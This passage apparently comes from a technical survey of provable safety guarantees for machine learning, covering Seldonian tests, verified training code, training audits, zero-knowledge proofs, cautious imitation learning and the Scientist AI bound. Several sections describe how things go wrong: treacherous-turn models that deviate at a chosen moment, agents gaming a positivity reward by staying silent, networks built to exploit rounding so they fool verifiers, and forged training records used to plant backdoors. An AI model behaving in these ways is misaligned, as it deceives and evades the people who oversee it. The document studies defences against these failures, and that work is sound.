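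If the cost model wrongly gives some harmful answers low scores, the theorem still holds, but the language model may be harmful. Training can make this worse by steering the language model towards those answers. Chittepu and colleagues describe the same effect for reward models, where the score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem, because the same cost model scores the answers. People would have to judge a sample of the answers themselves.

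The test also uses Student's t-test, and the theorem assumes that the scores are normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues had warned against turning a quasi-Seldonian algorithm into a Seldonian one by adding an assumption that may not hold. With 4,000 prompts, the error from assuming normality is probably small. An appendix gives a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires scores within fixed limits. If the scores had a range of 40 points, that version would add about 0.7 to the average. Both versions assume that users' prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

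### Moving only part of the way from a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a new model's behaviour can depart from that of an existing safe model, instead of accepting or rejecting the new model outright. Both models are policies that give each possible action a probability. The method combines them by taking, for each action, the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

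For example, suppose the safe policy chooses a cautious action 90% of the time and a risky one 10% of the time, while the new policy chooses them 20% and 80% of the time. With β = 1, the smaller number is 0.2 for the cautious action and 0.1 for the risky one, so the combined policy takes the risky action one third of the time. With β = 2, it does so half the time. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a β of 8 or more gives the new one. If the risky action causes harm in 30% of cases and the cautious one never does, the combined policy with β = 1 causes harm 10% of the time.

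In practice, nobody knows these risks in advance, so the method estimates them from records of the safe policy's actions, giving more weight to actions that the combined policy would take more often. It starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next unknown case, would exceed the user's limit α. The method can set β before the new policy acts in the world.

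The same records serve to choose β and to justify the choice, which would normally invalidate the guarantee. Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is still at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.145.

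This theorem requires an already safe policy and a stable mix of situations. It also assumes exact weights, which the experiments only approximate. It limits the average risk over many repetitions of the procedure, so a particular set of records can still lead to a policy whose risk exceeds the limit. A Seldonian guarantee makes that outcome unlikely.

In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the design rules. The method kept the share of invalid proposals close to the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Limits this high can save laboratory work but are far too high to prevent serious harm. On three datasets where a program chose which examples to learn from,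 the method kept violations at the 20% limit while the program's predictions improved.

### Is this only a check of the network?

One objection to Seldonian algorithms is that their safety test is an ordinary network check presented as part of training. The test needs held-out data, like any other evaluation, and has to be repeated after every retraining. The theorem also doesn't describe how gradient descent behaves.

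Thomas and colleagues reply by distinguishing models from algorithms. A fixed model is either acceptable or not, so "this model is acceptable with probability 95%" makes no sense if the probability comes from the data. However, an algorithm can have a probability of returning an unacceptable model, and the designer can limit that probability before any data exist. The complete procedure, including the test, therefore has a procedure guarantee, which covers every source of data and every optimiser.

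This guarantee comes from the rule for rejecting models, so it can hold even if the hypothesis class consists mostly of unacceptable ones. An ordinary evaluation can use the same statistics, but it leaves the developer free to choose the threshold after seeing the results, or to keep retraining until a model passes. A Seldonian algorithm fixes these decisions in advance, and the guarantee holds only if the developer doesn't keep rerunning it to get a pass.

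The objection is right that such a theorem does not guarantee success. Proving that the algorithm usually returns a useful model would require proving that training usually finds a good candidate, which the final test was designed to avoid. The failure probability also applies to each run separately. A company that retrains every week with δ = 0.05 and new test data could release an unacceptable model two or three times a year without contradicting the theorem.

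## From a proved procedure to the network that was actually produced

A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee holds even if the code that trains its candidates is full of bugs, but most other guarantees about training depend on the code being correct. If a programmer forgets to clip one layer's gradients in DP-SGD, for example, the privacy guarantee no longer holds, and the mistake may not be detectable from the finished network. A theorem may also fail to apply to a finished network because the hardware made arithmetic errors or the record of the training run is false.

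### Proving that the code computes the right gradients

Bugs in training code are hard to notice because poor results have many other possible causes, such as noisy data or a badly chosen model. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) mention a model whose loss kept growing midway through training with Theano, a software library then almost ten years old. Theano's developers needed several experiments to agree that a bug was the likely cause, and they had not found it when the paper appeared.

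Selsam and colleagues built Certigrad, the first machine learning system developed together with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. They wrote both the program and the proof in Lean. A small example shows how this exposes bugs. Suppose a programmer needs the slope of the function ln(1 + eˣ) and writes 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean applies the rules of calculus and reduces the claim that this is correct to

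1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false unless x = 0. The proof fails, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used.

Certigrad's main theorem covers networks that make random choices while they compute. It states that the gradients are unbiased, which means that

average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average loss,

where both averages are over the random choices. The theorem holds for every network built from Certigrad's operations that meets certain conditions, for example that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist. While working on the proof, Selsam and colleagues found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

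To save work, the developers assumed standard facts of calculus instead of proving them, which is risky because a single false assumption can make every theorem provable. For example, the rule x/x = 1 needs the condition x ≠ 0. Without it, 0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. The first draft deliberately left out some conditions of this kind, and adding them later changed the theorem but not the program.

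On a small network for handwritten digits, Certigrad trained as well as TensorFlow and took 7% longer per pass through the data. The proof doesn't cover the floating-point arithmetic or the ordinary matrix library that Certigrad used to reach that speed.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to many more kinds of network, including transformers. It represents a network as a graph of basic operations, such as matrix multiplication. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, goes through the graph from the output to the inputs, multiplying slopes as it goes. If a value feeds into several later operations, the program has to add up their contributions. For x² + 3x, the contributions are 2x and 3, so the slope is 2x + 3, but a program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 3.

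Their theorem states that backpropagation returns the exact derivative for every input and every graph whose array sizes match, provided the rule for each basic operation is correct. ReLU needs an extra condition at 0 because it has no derivative there.

The theorem does not cover GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. TorchLean can call them, but George and colleagues assume that the kernels match the formal definitions, which they can test but have not proved. Computation that avoids unverified arithmetic altogether is very slow. In an experiment on training a controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and 1,212 seconds with arithmetic that Lean defines bit by bit, about 80,000 times as long.

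Correct gradients don't show what a network will learn. In the one-parameter example, the formula for the slope is equally correct whether the label is 2 or 50, and a language model trained on malicious text with correct gradients will learn to write malicious text. These theorems only rule out the program following the slope of a function other than the one its designers wrote down.

### Splitting one training step across thousands of chips

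Training a large model also requires dividing each step among many processors, which can introduce new mistakes. Suppose four examples have gradients 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3. One processor handles the first three and another handles the fourth. If the program then averages the two processors' averages, 2 and 6, it gets 4, and training continues with the wrong gradient and no error message.

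*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs related to this division of work in three widely used training systems. Its tool takes two descriptions of a training step, one for a single imaginary device and one for the real cluster. It replaces the numbers with symbols, derives a formula for each result, and uses an automatic solver to look for an input on which the two versions differ. If no such input exists, they agree for every batch of data and every setting of the weights, so the guarantee holds at each step of every run that divides the work this way.

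Formulas for billions of weights would be too large for any solver, so the tool shrinks the arrays first. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula with different inputs, and Lu and colleagues prove that if the small versions match, the full-size versions do too. The tool also cuts the network into stages and compares them separately. If every stage matches, the whole network matches.

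| Model | Parameters | Processors in the plan | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 512 | 0.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 512 | 7.5 hours |
| Llama 3 | 405 billion | 8,192 | 47 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 billion | 128 | 0.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 billion | 512 | 3.5 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 2,048 | 31 hours |

Even two days is short compared with the weeks or months it takes to train such models. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs, and the tool caught each within a minute. It also found two new kinds of error in plans from nnScaler, the training framework it works with.

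The method can handle such large models because it proves only a limited claim. It assumes that the single-device version is what the developers want, and it compares formulas over exact real numbers. It does not cover GPU kernels, the software that passes data between processors, or bugs in memory management. Users can also tell it to treat certain deliberate approximations as exact.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

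The common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so the same program can return different results for the same input.

This can undermine certificates for finished networks. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that bounds for exact arithmetic need not contain the deployed network's output, and they build networks that exploit the difference. A calculation like the one above can act as a switch that gives 1 on one computer and 0 on another, and the rest of the network can behave differently depending on the result. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying with more digits doesn't help, because the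 deployed network still uses fewer.

An attacker who builds such a network needs to know a good deal about the computer that will run it. The experiments do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for networks that nobody has manipulated.

Rounding errors in each training step also affect all later steps. How much this matters depends on the theorem. Zhu and colleagues give bounds for reasoning models that apply to whatever file training produces, and they measured accuracy on the rounded model itself, so rounding during training cannot invalidate the bounds. But a method that encloses all reachable parameters has to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and allow for every order in which the processors might add the numbers. For differential privacy, SampCert solves the problem for the noise but not for the rest of the training program.

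Two approaches could narrow the gap. George and colleagues define 32-bit arithmetic in Lean and prove how its basic operations relate to exact ones, as long as no number becomes too large for the format. It is still an assumption that a given chip follows that definition. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits after the point, so its rounding errors have a known limit.

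### Rerunning parts of the training

Proving that training code is correct does not show that a particular network came from it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that developers keep a transcript of each large training run, containing the data, the settings and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. They would give inspectors hashes of these files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it is practically impossible to find two files with the same hash, so a developer could not swap the data later without detection. An inspector could then pick two neighbouring checkpoints and check that training from the first, with the recorded data and random seed, leads to the second.

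Checking a random selection of segments catches large-scale fabrication but can easily miss a small change. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false and the inspector reruns 100, the chance of catching at least one is about 65%. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. One false segment may be enough to plant a backdoor.

A developer with a genuine transcript could also have carried out other runs and kept the most convenient one, which would undermine any guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ. The proposal therefore includes changing the chips so that their built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every snapshot to a transcript. Countries that produce chips would track them, so that nobody could assemble a large hidden stock.

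Because of hardware noise, an auditor has to accept small differences between the recorded weights and those from a rerun, which gives a dishonest developer room to make small changes. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove most of these differences by computing with more digits than the model needs and rounding the intermediate results. For example, 0.41327 and 0.41329 both become 0.413. But 0.41349 and 0.41351 become 0.413 and 0.414, so in close cases the developer records which way the result was rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The auditor needs enough computing power to repeat the training, and the developer has to trust the auditor with the data.

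Researchers have shown that some schemes for checking training records accept forged ones.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the data and weights but keeps them secret. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation.

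These proofs turn the steps of a computation into equations between polynomials and test the equations at random points. For example, (x + 1)(x + 2) equals x² + 3x + 2. If a dishonest developer claims it equals x² + 4x + 2, the two sides agree only at x = 0. A verifier who picks x at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values will almost certainly notice the error. Operations such as softmax don't fit this form, so the developer proves instead that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table.

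*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that proving training was done correctly is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished network, because training runs for a long time, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve chance. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves each step separately and then merges the proofs into one short proof.

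According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, while another system took about 100 hours to prove that a model with 41,000 parameters was trained with differential privacy. Proving time varies greatly with the design of the network and the proof system. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for a different network with 10 million parameters. For the image classifier, Srivastava and colleagues estimate that rerunning the training is about 220 times more efficient than proving it with Kaizen.

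*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a small adaptor, as in LoRA, as the natural starting point because it is easier to prove. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, far more than earlier systems could handle. Each step used one training example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. At 249 seconds per example, proving the fine-tuning of the slowest model on 10,000 examples would take about 29 days, excluding the commitments. Training a large language model from scratch takes vastly more computation, and Liang and colleagues consider a direct proof of every step impractical with current techniques.

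Their own method avoids the problem by proving nothing about how training proceeded. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves the model's score on them. They add up separate measurements of the main operations to estimate that proving would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens. The proof covers only a single network, but a Seldonian algorithm could use such a proof for its final test. Proving the results on 10,000 such texts would take about 15 days on one graphics processor.

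Liang and colleagues' proofs apply to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number multiples of a small unit. If the company deploys the original weights, the deployed network differs slightly from the one the proofs cover.

### What still has to be trusted

Suppose a developer had a machine-checked theorem about a training algorithm and a zero-knowledge proof of the entire run. Nobody would need to trust the developer's chips or training code, because a wrong result would almost certainly fail the check. People who rely on the network would still have to trust the following:

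- The theorem says what its readers think it says, and its axioms are true.
- The programs that check the two proofs are correct, and so are the compilers and computers that run them.
- The rounded arithmetic in the proof of the run is close enough to the algorithm in the theorem for the guarantee to carry over.
- The cryptography is secure. Liao and colleagues' proofs, for example, depend on the unproved assumption that nobody can compute certain discrete logarithms in a reasonable time.
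- The data are what the theorem assumes. A commitment fixes which files the run used, but it does not show that the examples are independent draws from the right source or that the labels are correct.
- The random choices were really random, and the developer did not try many seeds or discard unwelcome runs.
- The company is running the network it has the proof for. Separate zero-knowledge proofs can establish this for individual answers, at additional cost.

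## An imitation learner that keeps unlikely events unlikely

The error bounds for language models hold only while new inputs come from the same source as the training data. A learner that acts in the world can break that condition, because its actions change what it encounters next. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a theorem about such a learner, which imitates a person called the demonstrator. The theorem limits the probability of events that would have been extremely unlikely if the demonstrator had been in charge.

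At each step, either the learner or the demonstrator picks an action, and the environment responds. Earlier theory let the environment restart, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. Here the environment never resets, so everything happens in a single run and training never ends. The environment can be anything, and its responses can depend on everything that has happened so far. The learner starts with a list of models, which can be infinite, and the demonstrator's behaviour only has to match one of them. For example, the list could contain every linear-time program that computes a way of acting, with shorter programs given more prior weight.

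### One step of the algorithm

The learner weights each model by its probability given the demonstrator's actions so far, then ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model in its top set if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number fixed in advance.

Suppose the learner handles invoices and can either pay one or hold it. It has three models of the demonstrator.

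| Model | Weight | Probability of paying | Probability of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With α = 0.05, all three are in the top set. The learner gives each action the lowest probability that any of the three assigns it, so it pays with probability 0.7 and holds with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks the demonstrator to act.

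If B is the true model, the invoice gets paid with probability 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.86, compared with 0.8 if the demonstrator acts alone. The weights change only when the demonstrator acts. If the learner asks and the demonstrator holds the invoice, the new weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

### The theorem

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions and θₖ the probability of asking at step k. Define

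s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … ≤ s.

The second result bounds the expected number of requests for help in the first t steps by t^(2/3) · s^(1/3). The expected share of steps with a request therefore goes to zero as t grows, although the total number of requests can still grow without limit.

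For the main result, take any event B in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. With z = (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3, the probability that B happens under the learner while the true model stays in the top set is at most

t²s / (27 · (ln z − ln ln(1 + z))³).

This limit goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. The total probability of B is at most this limit plus α/w.

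The main result also needs a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it.

This guarantee is about the training procedure, and it covers every environment and every demonstrator on the list. The list may contain dangerous models, so the guarantee comes from how the learner uses the models, not from the list itself.

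### Why a model cannot wait for its moment

The proof first shows that the true model is unlikely to drop out of the top set. The model is in the set as long as its weight is above α, which means its inverse weight is below 1/α. In the example, B has weight 0.3, so its inverse weight is about 3.33. If the demonstrator acts, the inverse weight becomes 3.54 after a payment and 2.5 after a hold. The average, 0.8 · 3.54 + 0.2 · 2.5, is again 3.33. In general, the inverse weight of the true model never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w.

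While it is there, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Requests for help can add at most θ times the demonstrator's probability. At each step, therefore,

learner's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) · demonstrator's probability.

Multiplying these factors over all the steps limits how much more likely any sequence of events can become. θ is limited because the learner asks only when its top models disagree, and each answer lowers the weight of the models that predicted it badly.

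AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which a model predicts the demonstrator perfectly for years and then, at a moment the model itself determines, predicts something harmful. Tests before that moment cannot distinguish the treacherous model from the true one.

This learner doesn't need to tell the treacherous model from the true one in advance. Suppose that one day the treacherous model assigns probability 1 to the demonstrator wiring money to a fraudster, and the true model assigns it 0. The lowest probability for that action is 0, so the learner can't take it on its own. The treacherous model assigns 0 to every other action, so the learner can't take those either and is certain to ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator does something else, and the treacherous model's weight drops to 0 after causing one request for help. A standard Bayesian imitator, which averages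 its models' predictions by weight, would have wired the money with a probability equal to the treacherous model's weight.

### How strong the guarantee is in numbers

The main bound is vacuous for almost any event that the demonstrator could cause. The proof can limit the learner's probability to less than 1 only if p is below exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)). Even in a very easy case, with two actions, w = 1/2, α = 0.01 and only 100 steps, s is 120 million and p has to be below about 10⁻⁴⁶¹⁵.

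The theorem is much stronger for things the demonstrator would never do. If p is exactly 0, the learner can't cause the event while the true model is in the top set, so the total probability of the event over the learner's whole run is at most α/w. However, many models, such as those that end in a softmax, never assign a probability of exactly 0.

The single-step inequality is also useful for actions that are dangerous in themselves. If the demonstrator's probability of taking such an action is at most one in a billion in every situation, the learner's is at most twice that. Over a million steps, the probability that the learner ever takes the action is at most 0.2% plus α/w. The weakness of the main bound therefore matters mostly for disasters that build up over many steps.

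The algorithm may also do much better than the proof shows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, using 531,441 models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. A client quits when the recommendations clearly don't match their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. The theorem's limit on requests is useless here, because s is about 10⁵⁰. But if all models start with equal weight, α/w is about one in 190 million, which limits the chance that the learner ever sends a client who insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one.

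### Does the list contain the demonstrator?

The theorem assumes that one of the models matches the demonstrator exactly (realisability). Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many settings and hope that a close match would be enough, but they have not proved it. The user must also choose α well below w without knowing w. If the user keeps α proportional to w, halving w makes s sixteen times larger.

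When Cohen announced the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that w might be far too small. Christiano imagined N models, one true and the rest treacherous, and N important decisions. At each decision, one treacherous model makes a false prediction. The learner has to ask every time, so the number of requests grows with 1/w.

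Cohen agreed that no bound for this algorithm could be better than that, but thought the example was unrealistic. He argued that early data would quickly rule out most models and raise the weight of the true one. After that, the number of requests would depend on how much more weight the treacherous models have than the true one. Christiano replied that if describing the true model takes 100 more bits than describing an effective treacherous one, there could be 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models ahead of it.

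Cohen and Christiano disagreed about which kind of model is simpler. Cohen expected the true model to be simpler, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to deviate from it. Christiano pointed out that a short program can generate and run a longer one, so a treacherous model might contain a compressed version of the demonstrator. Neither had a proof. The theorem holds either way, but their answers imply very different numbers of requests.

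### The cost of asking and of computing

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) raised further objections. Comparing 100 models takes about 100 times as much computation as running one, and 100 might be far too few. Demski estimated that a list containing an exact copy of a human brain would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ models. Cohen answered that any powerful learner has to consider many hypotheses anyway and could keep the runners-up. But as Demski replied, deep learning trains one network at a time, so getting N independent networks takes N training runs. Agreement among the networks also provides no protection if they all have the same flaw.

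Demski's most serious objection was that a treacherous model can choose when the learner asks for help. It could make a self-driving car ask in the middle of an emergency. Cohen replied that the learner imitates what the person would do after taking over. If a person couldn't prevent a crash at such short notice, an accurate imitator wouldn't prevent it either. To imitate a driver who has been paying attention, the system would have to warn the person several steps ahead, which would cause some false alarms.

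Demski also worried that asking for help could itself have harmful effects. The theorem can't settle this, because the fairness condition assumes there are no such effects. The theorem also assumes that somebody is always available to help. The learner needs this most at the start, when it knows nothing about the demonstrator and may have to ask at almost every step.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the learner is only as safe as the person it imitates. If the demonstrator would cause an accident in 5% of cases, the theorem gives no reason to expect the learner to cause fewer.

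Developers also have no practical way to run the algorithm on large networks. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger argued that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Vanessa Kosoy answered that even a perfect Bayesian can end up with a treacherous model, so solving the problem for that case is still progress. The theorem about Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals, instead bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor.

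In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments, including an earlier one by Christiano, that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction. They explain where they think each argument goes wrong, but these explanations are weaker support for safety than a theorem would be.

### Reinforcement learning close to a trusted policy

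Developers often train a language model to imitate human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. To keep the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward, they limit how far it can move from the original imitator, measured by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit can fail if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian that considers every computable hypothesis.

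The proof uses the same kind of treacherous model. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the demonstrator will pursue the reward. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the second hypothesis has at least a millionth of the first one's prior weight. More training data can't reduce this ratio, because both hypotheses predict all of it equally well. When the event occurs, the agent can start pursuing the reward, which adds about 14 nats (20 · ln 2) of KL divergence. This is added only once, because the imitator then predicts that the new behaviour will continue.

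The event has to be simple to describe, but simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity, so collecting more data fixes the problem very slowly.

In one experiment, agents based on the language model Mixtral played a teacher talking to a student and received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. With a KL budget of 20 for the whole conversation, the agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with these agents, and in 85% of comparisons with agents trained with a budget of 10.

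The experiment supports part of the theory, since a small budget was enough to switch the model to simple behaviour that few human teachers would show. But the theory also predicts that behaviour is simple because it earns nearly the highest possible reward, and the experiment doesn't test that.

The cautious imitator from 2022 would solve the problem in theory. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, neither would any such agent with a finite budget. But the agent must sometimes refuse to act or ask for help, and the limit may also keep it from using abilities that no human has.

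Cohen and colleagues could not test this solution because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator efficiently. They suggest a group of separately trained models may be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the plausible hypotheses.

### Regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018 and updated in 2023, is a broader attempt to base AI alignment on theorems about learning. Its goal is to prove regret bounds for agents. Regret is the reward the best available policy would have received minus the reward the learner received. If the best policy would have received 900 over 1,000 steps and the learner received 850, the learner's regret is 50. A useful bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per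 step goes to zero.

Most algorithms with such bounds rely on trying every kind of behaviour, which is dangerous if some mistakes can't be undone. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class learnable in the standard sense, both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero.

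In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to agents that earn rewards in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. Their agent transfers what it learns between similar states. They believe theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

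### Infra-Bayesianism

An agent that has to model the whole world can't realistically have an exact model of it on its list of hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses this by letting hypotheses be incomplete. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything that could happen. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if the set contains the real one. For example, the hypothesis "every second coin toss lands heads" makes no prediction about the other tosses. Kosoy argued in the 2021 discussion that an agent could use such hypotheses to model only the parts of reality it has enough computing power for.

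The agent chooses the action with the best guaranteed result. If one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and another with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the agent picks the second. The best guaranteed payout rate, 0.5, is also the standard for measuring regret.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for repeated choices of this kind, where the learner must learn which set of distributions is correct. In one special case, the expected regret over N rounds grows at most like D²√N, up to logarithmic factors, where D is the dimension of the problem. With D = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on average regret per round falls below 0.1 after about a million rounds. An earlier result for the same case has D in place of D², which would reduce the number of rounds to about 10,000.

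These bounds are for expected regret and, like the theorems about Q-learning, take the designer's choice of reward as given. Kosoy leaves open whether the regret is also low with high probability and when a computer can run such an algorithm efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up the second question. Extending the bounds to reinforcement learning is another open problem in the 2024 paper. It is important for safety because the paper studies repeated choices in which a bad choice harms the learner for only one round.

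## A bound on the chance that training yields a dangerous predictor

The cautious imitator stays safe by asking a person for help whenever its leading models disagree. Scientist AI, which the Montreal nonprofit LawZero is developing, has no such person to ask. It is supposed to be safe because it only makes predictions and has no goals of its own. But training could go wrong and produce a network that uses its predictions to steer events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the probability of this. The bound is the product of two constants, and the case for safety depends on both being small.

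### A predictor that learns who said what

The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its probability that y is true given x. It learns only from statements the developers can be confident are true. Since most text contains errors, opinions and lies, another program first rewrites the claims in it as records of who made them. A claim from the Flat Earth Society's website becomes a record that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of executed code and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts.

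The Predictor has to infer which claims are true. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a source would make it with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false. A record of the source making the claim raises the claim's probability to 80%. A record of a second, equally reliable source making the same claim raises the probability to 94% if the sources are independent, but leaves it at 80% if the second copied the first.

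The training target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from a prior over causal models of the world and the n records in the dataset. The loss J(Q) is zero if Q agrees with Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. During training, a second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that could explain a record. If the record is that somebody wrote x, the proposals must include "x is true", so the Predictor has to learn a probability for x itself.

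Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim, while the Predictor would mainly learn more about the people who make the claim. The same rewriting should keep the Predictor from adopting the goals people express in their writing.

A predictor can also acquire a goal through feedback. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. Rewarding a network whenever its published forecasts came true would likewise encourage it to make them come true. The loss therefore depends only on a fixed dataset, and developers may not choose between versions of the network based on the effects of their answers, for example by keeping the version users like best.

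The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, because someone can query what would happen if the system answered q. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Much of the rest of the design is also stated only as requirements. Bengio and colleagues do not provide an algorithm for rewriting the text, and nobody can compute Pₙ exactly.

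### The guardrail and the definition of danger

The designers choose a harmful event H, which is itself a hard problem. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of H if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by α or more.

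In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, and gives a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds of harm would rise by 3.75, from −4.6 to −0.85, so a guardrail with α = 1 would withhold the answer.

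The guardrail uses the Predictor's own estimates, so it can fail when the Predictor underestimates harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor Q dangerous if releasing whatever Q and its guardrail allow, instead of withholding every answer, raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe. With A_safe = 0.1 and a baseline risk of one in a million, the highest acceptable risk is about 1.1 in a million.

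These probabilities come from Pₙ, not from the real world. If the dataset contains no evidence of some hazard, Pₙ may not reflect it, and a Predictor that triggers the hazard can still count as safe.

Even Pₙ could be dangerous by this definition. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.01 could together raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that a system using Pₙ would stay within A_safe. They argue that, under this assumption, training with unlimited computation ends in a safe Predictor because Q approaches Pₙ. The theorem is needed for the imperfect networks produced before that point, which include every network anyone could deploy.

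### The theorem and its proof
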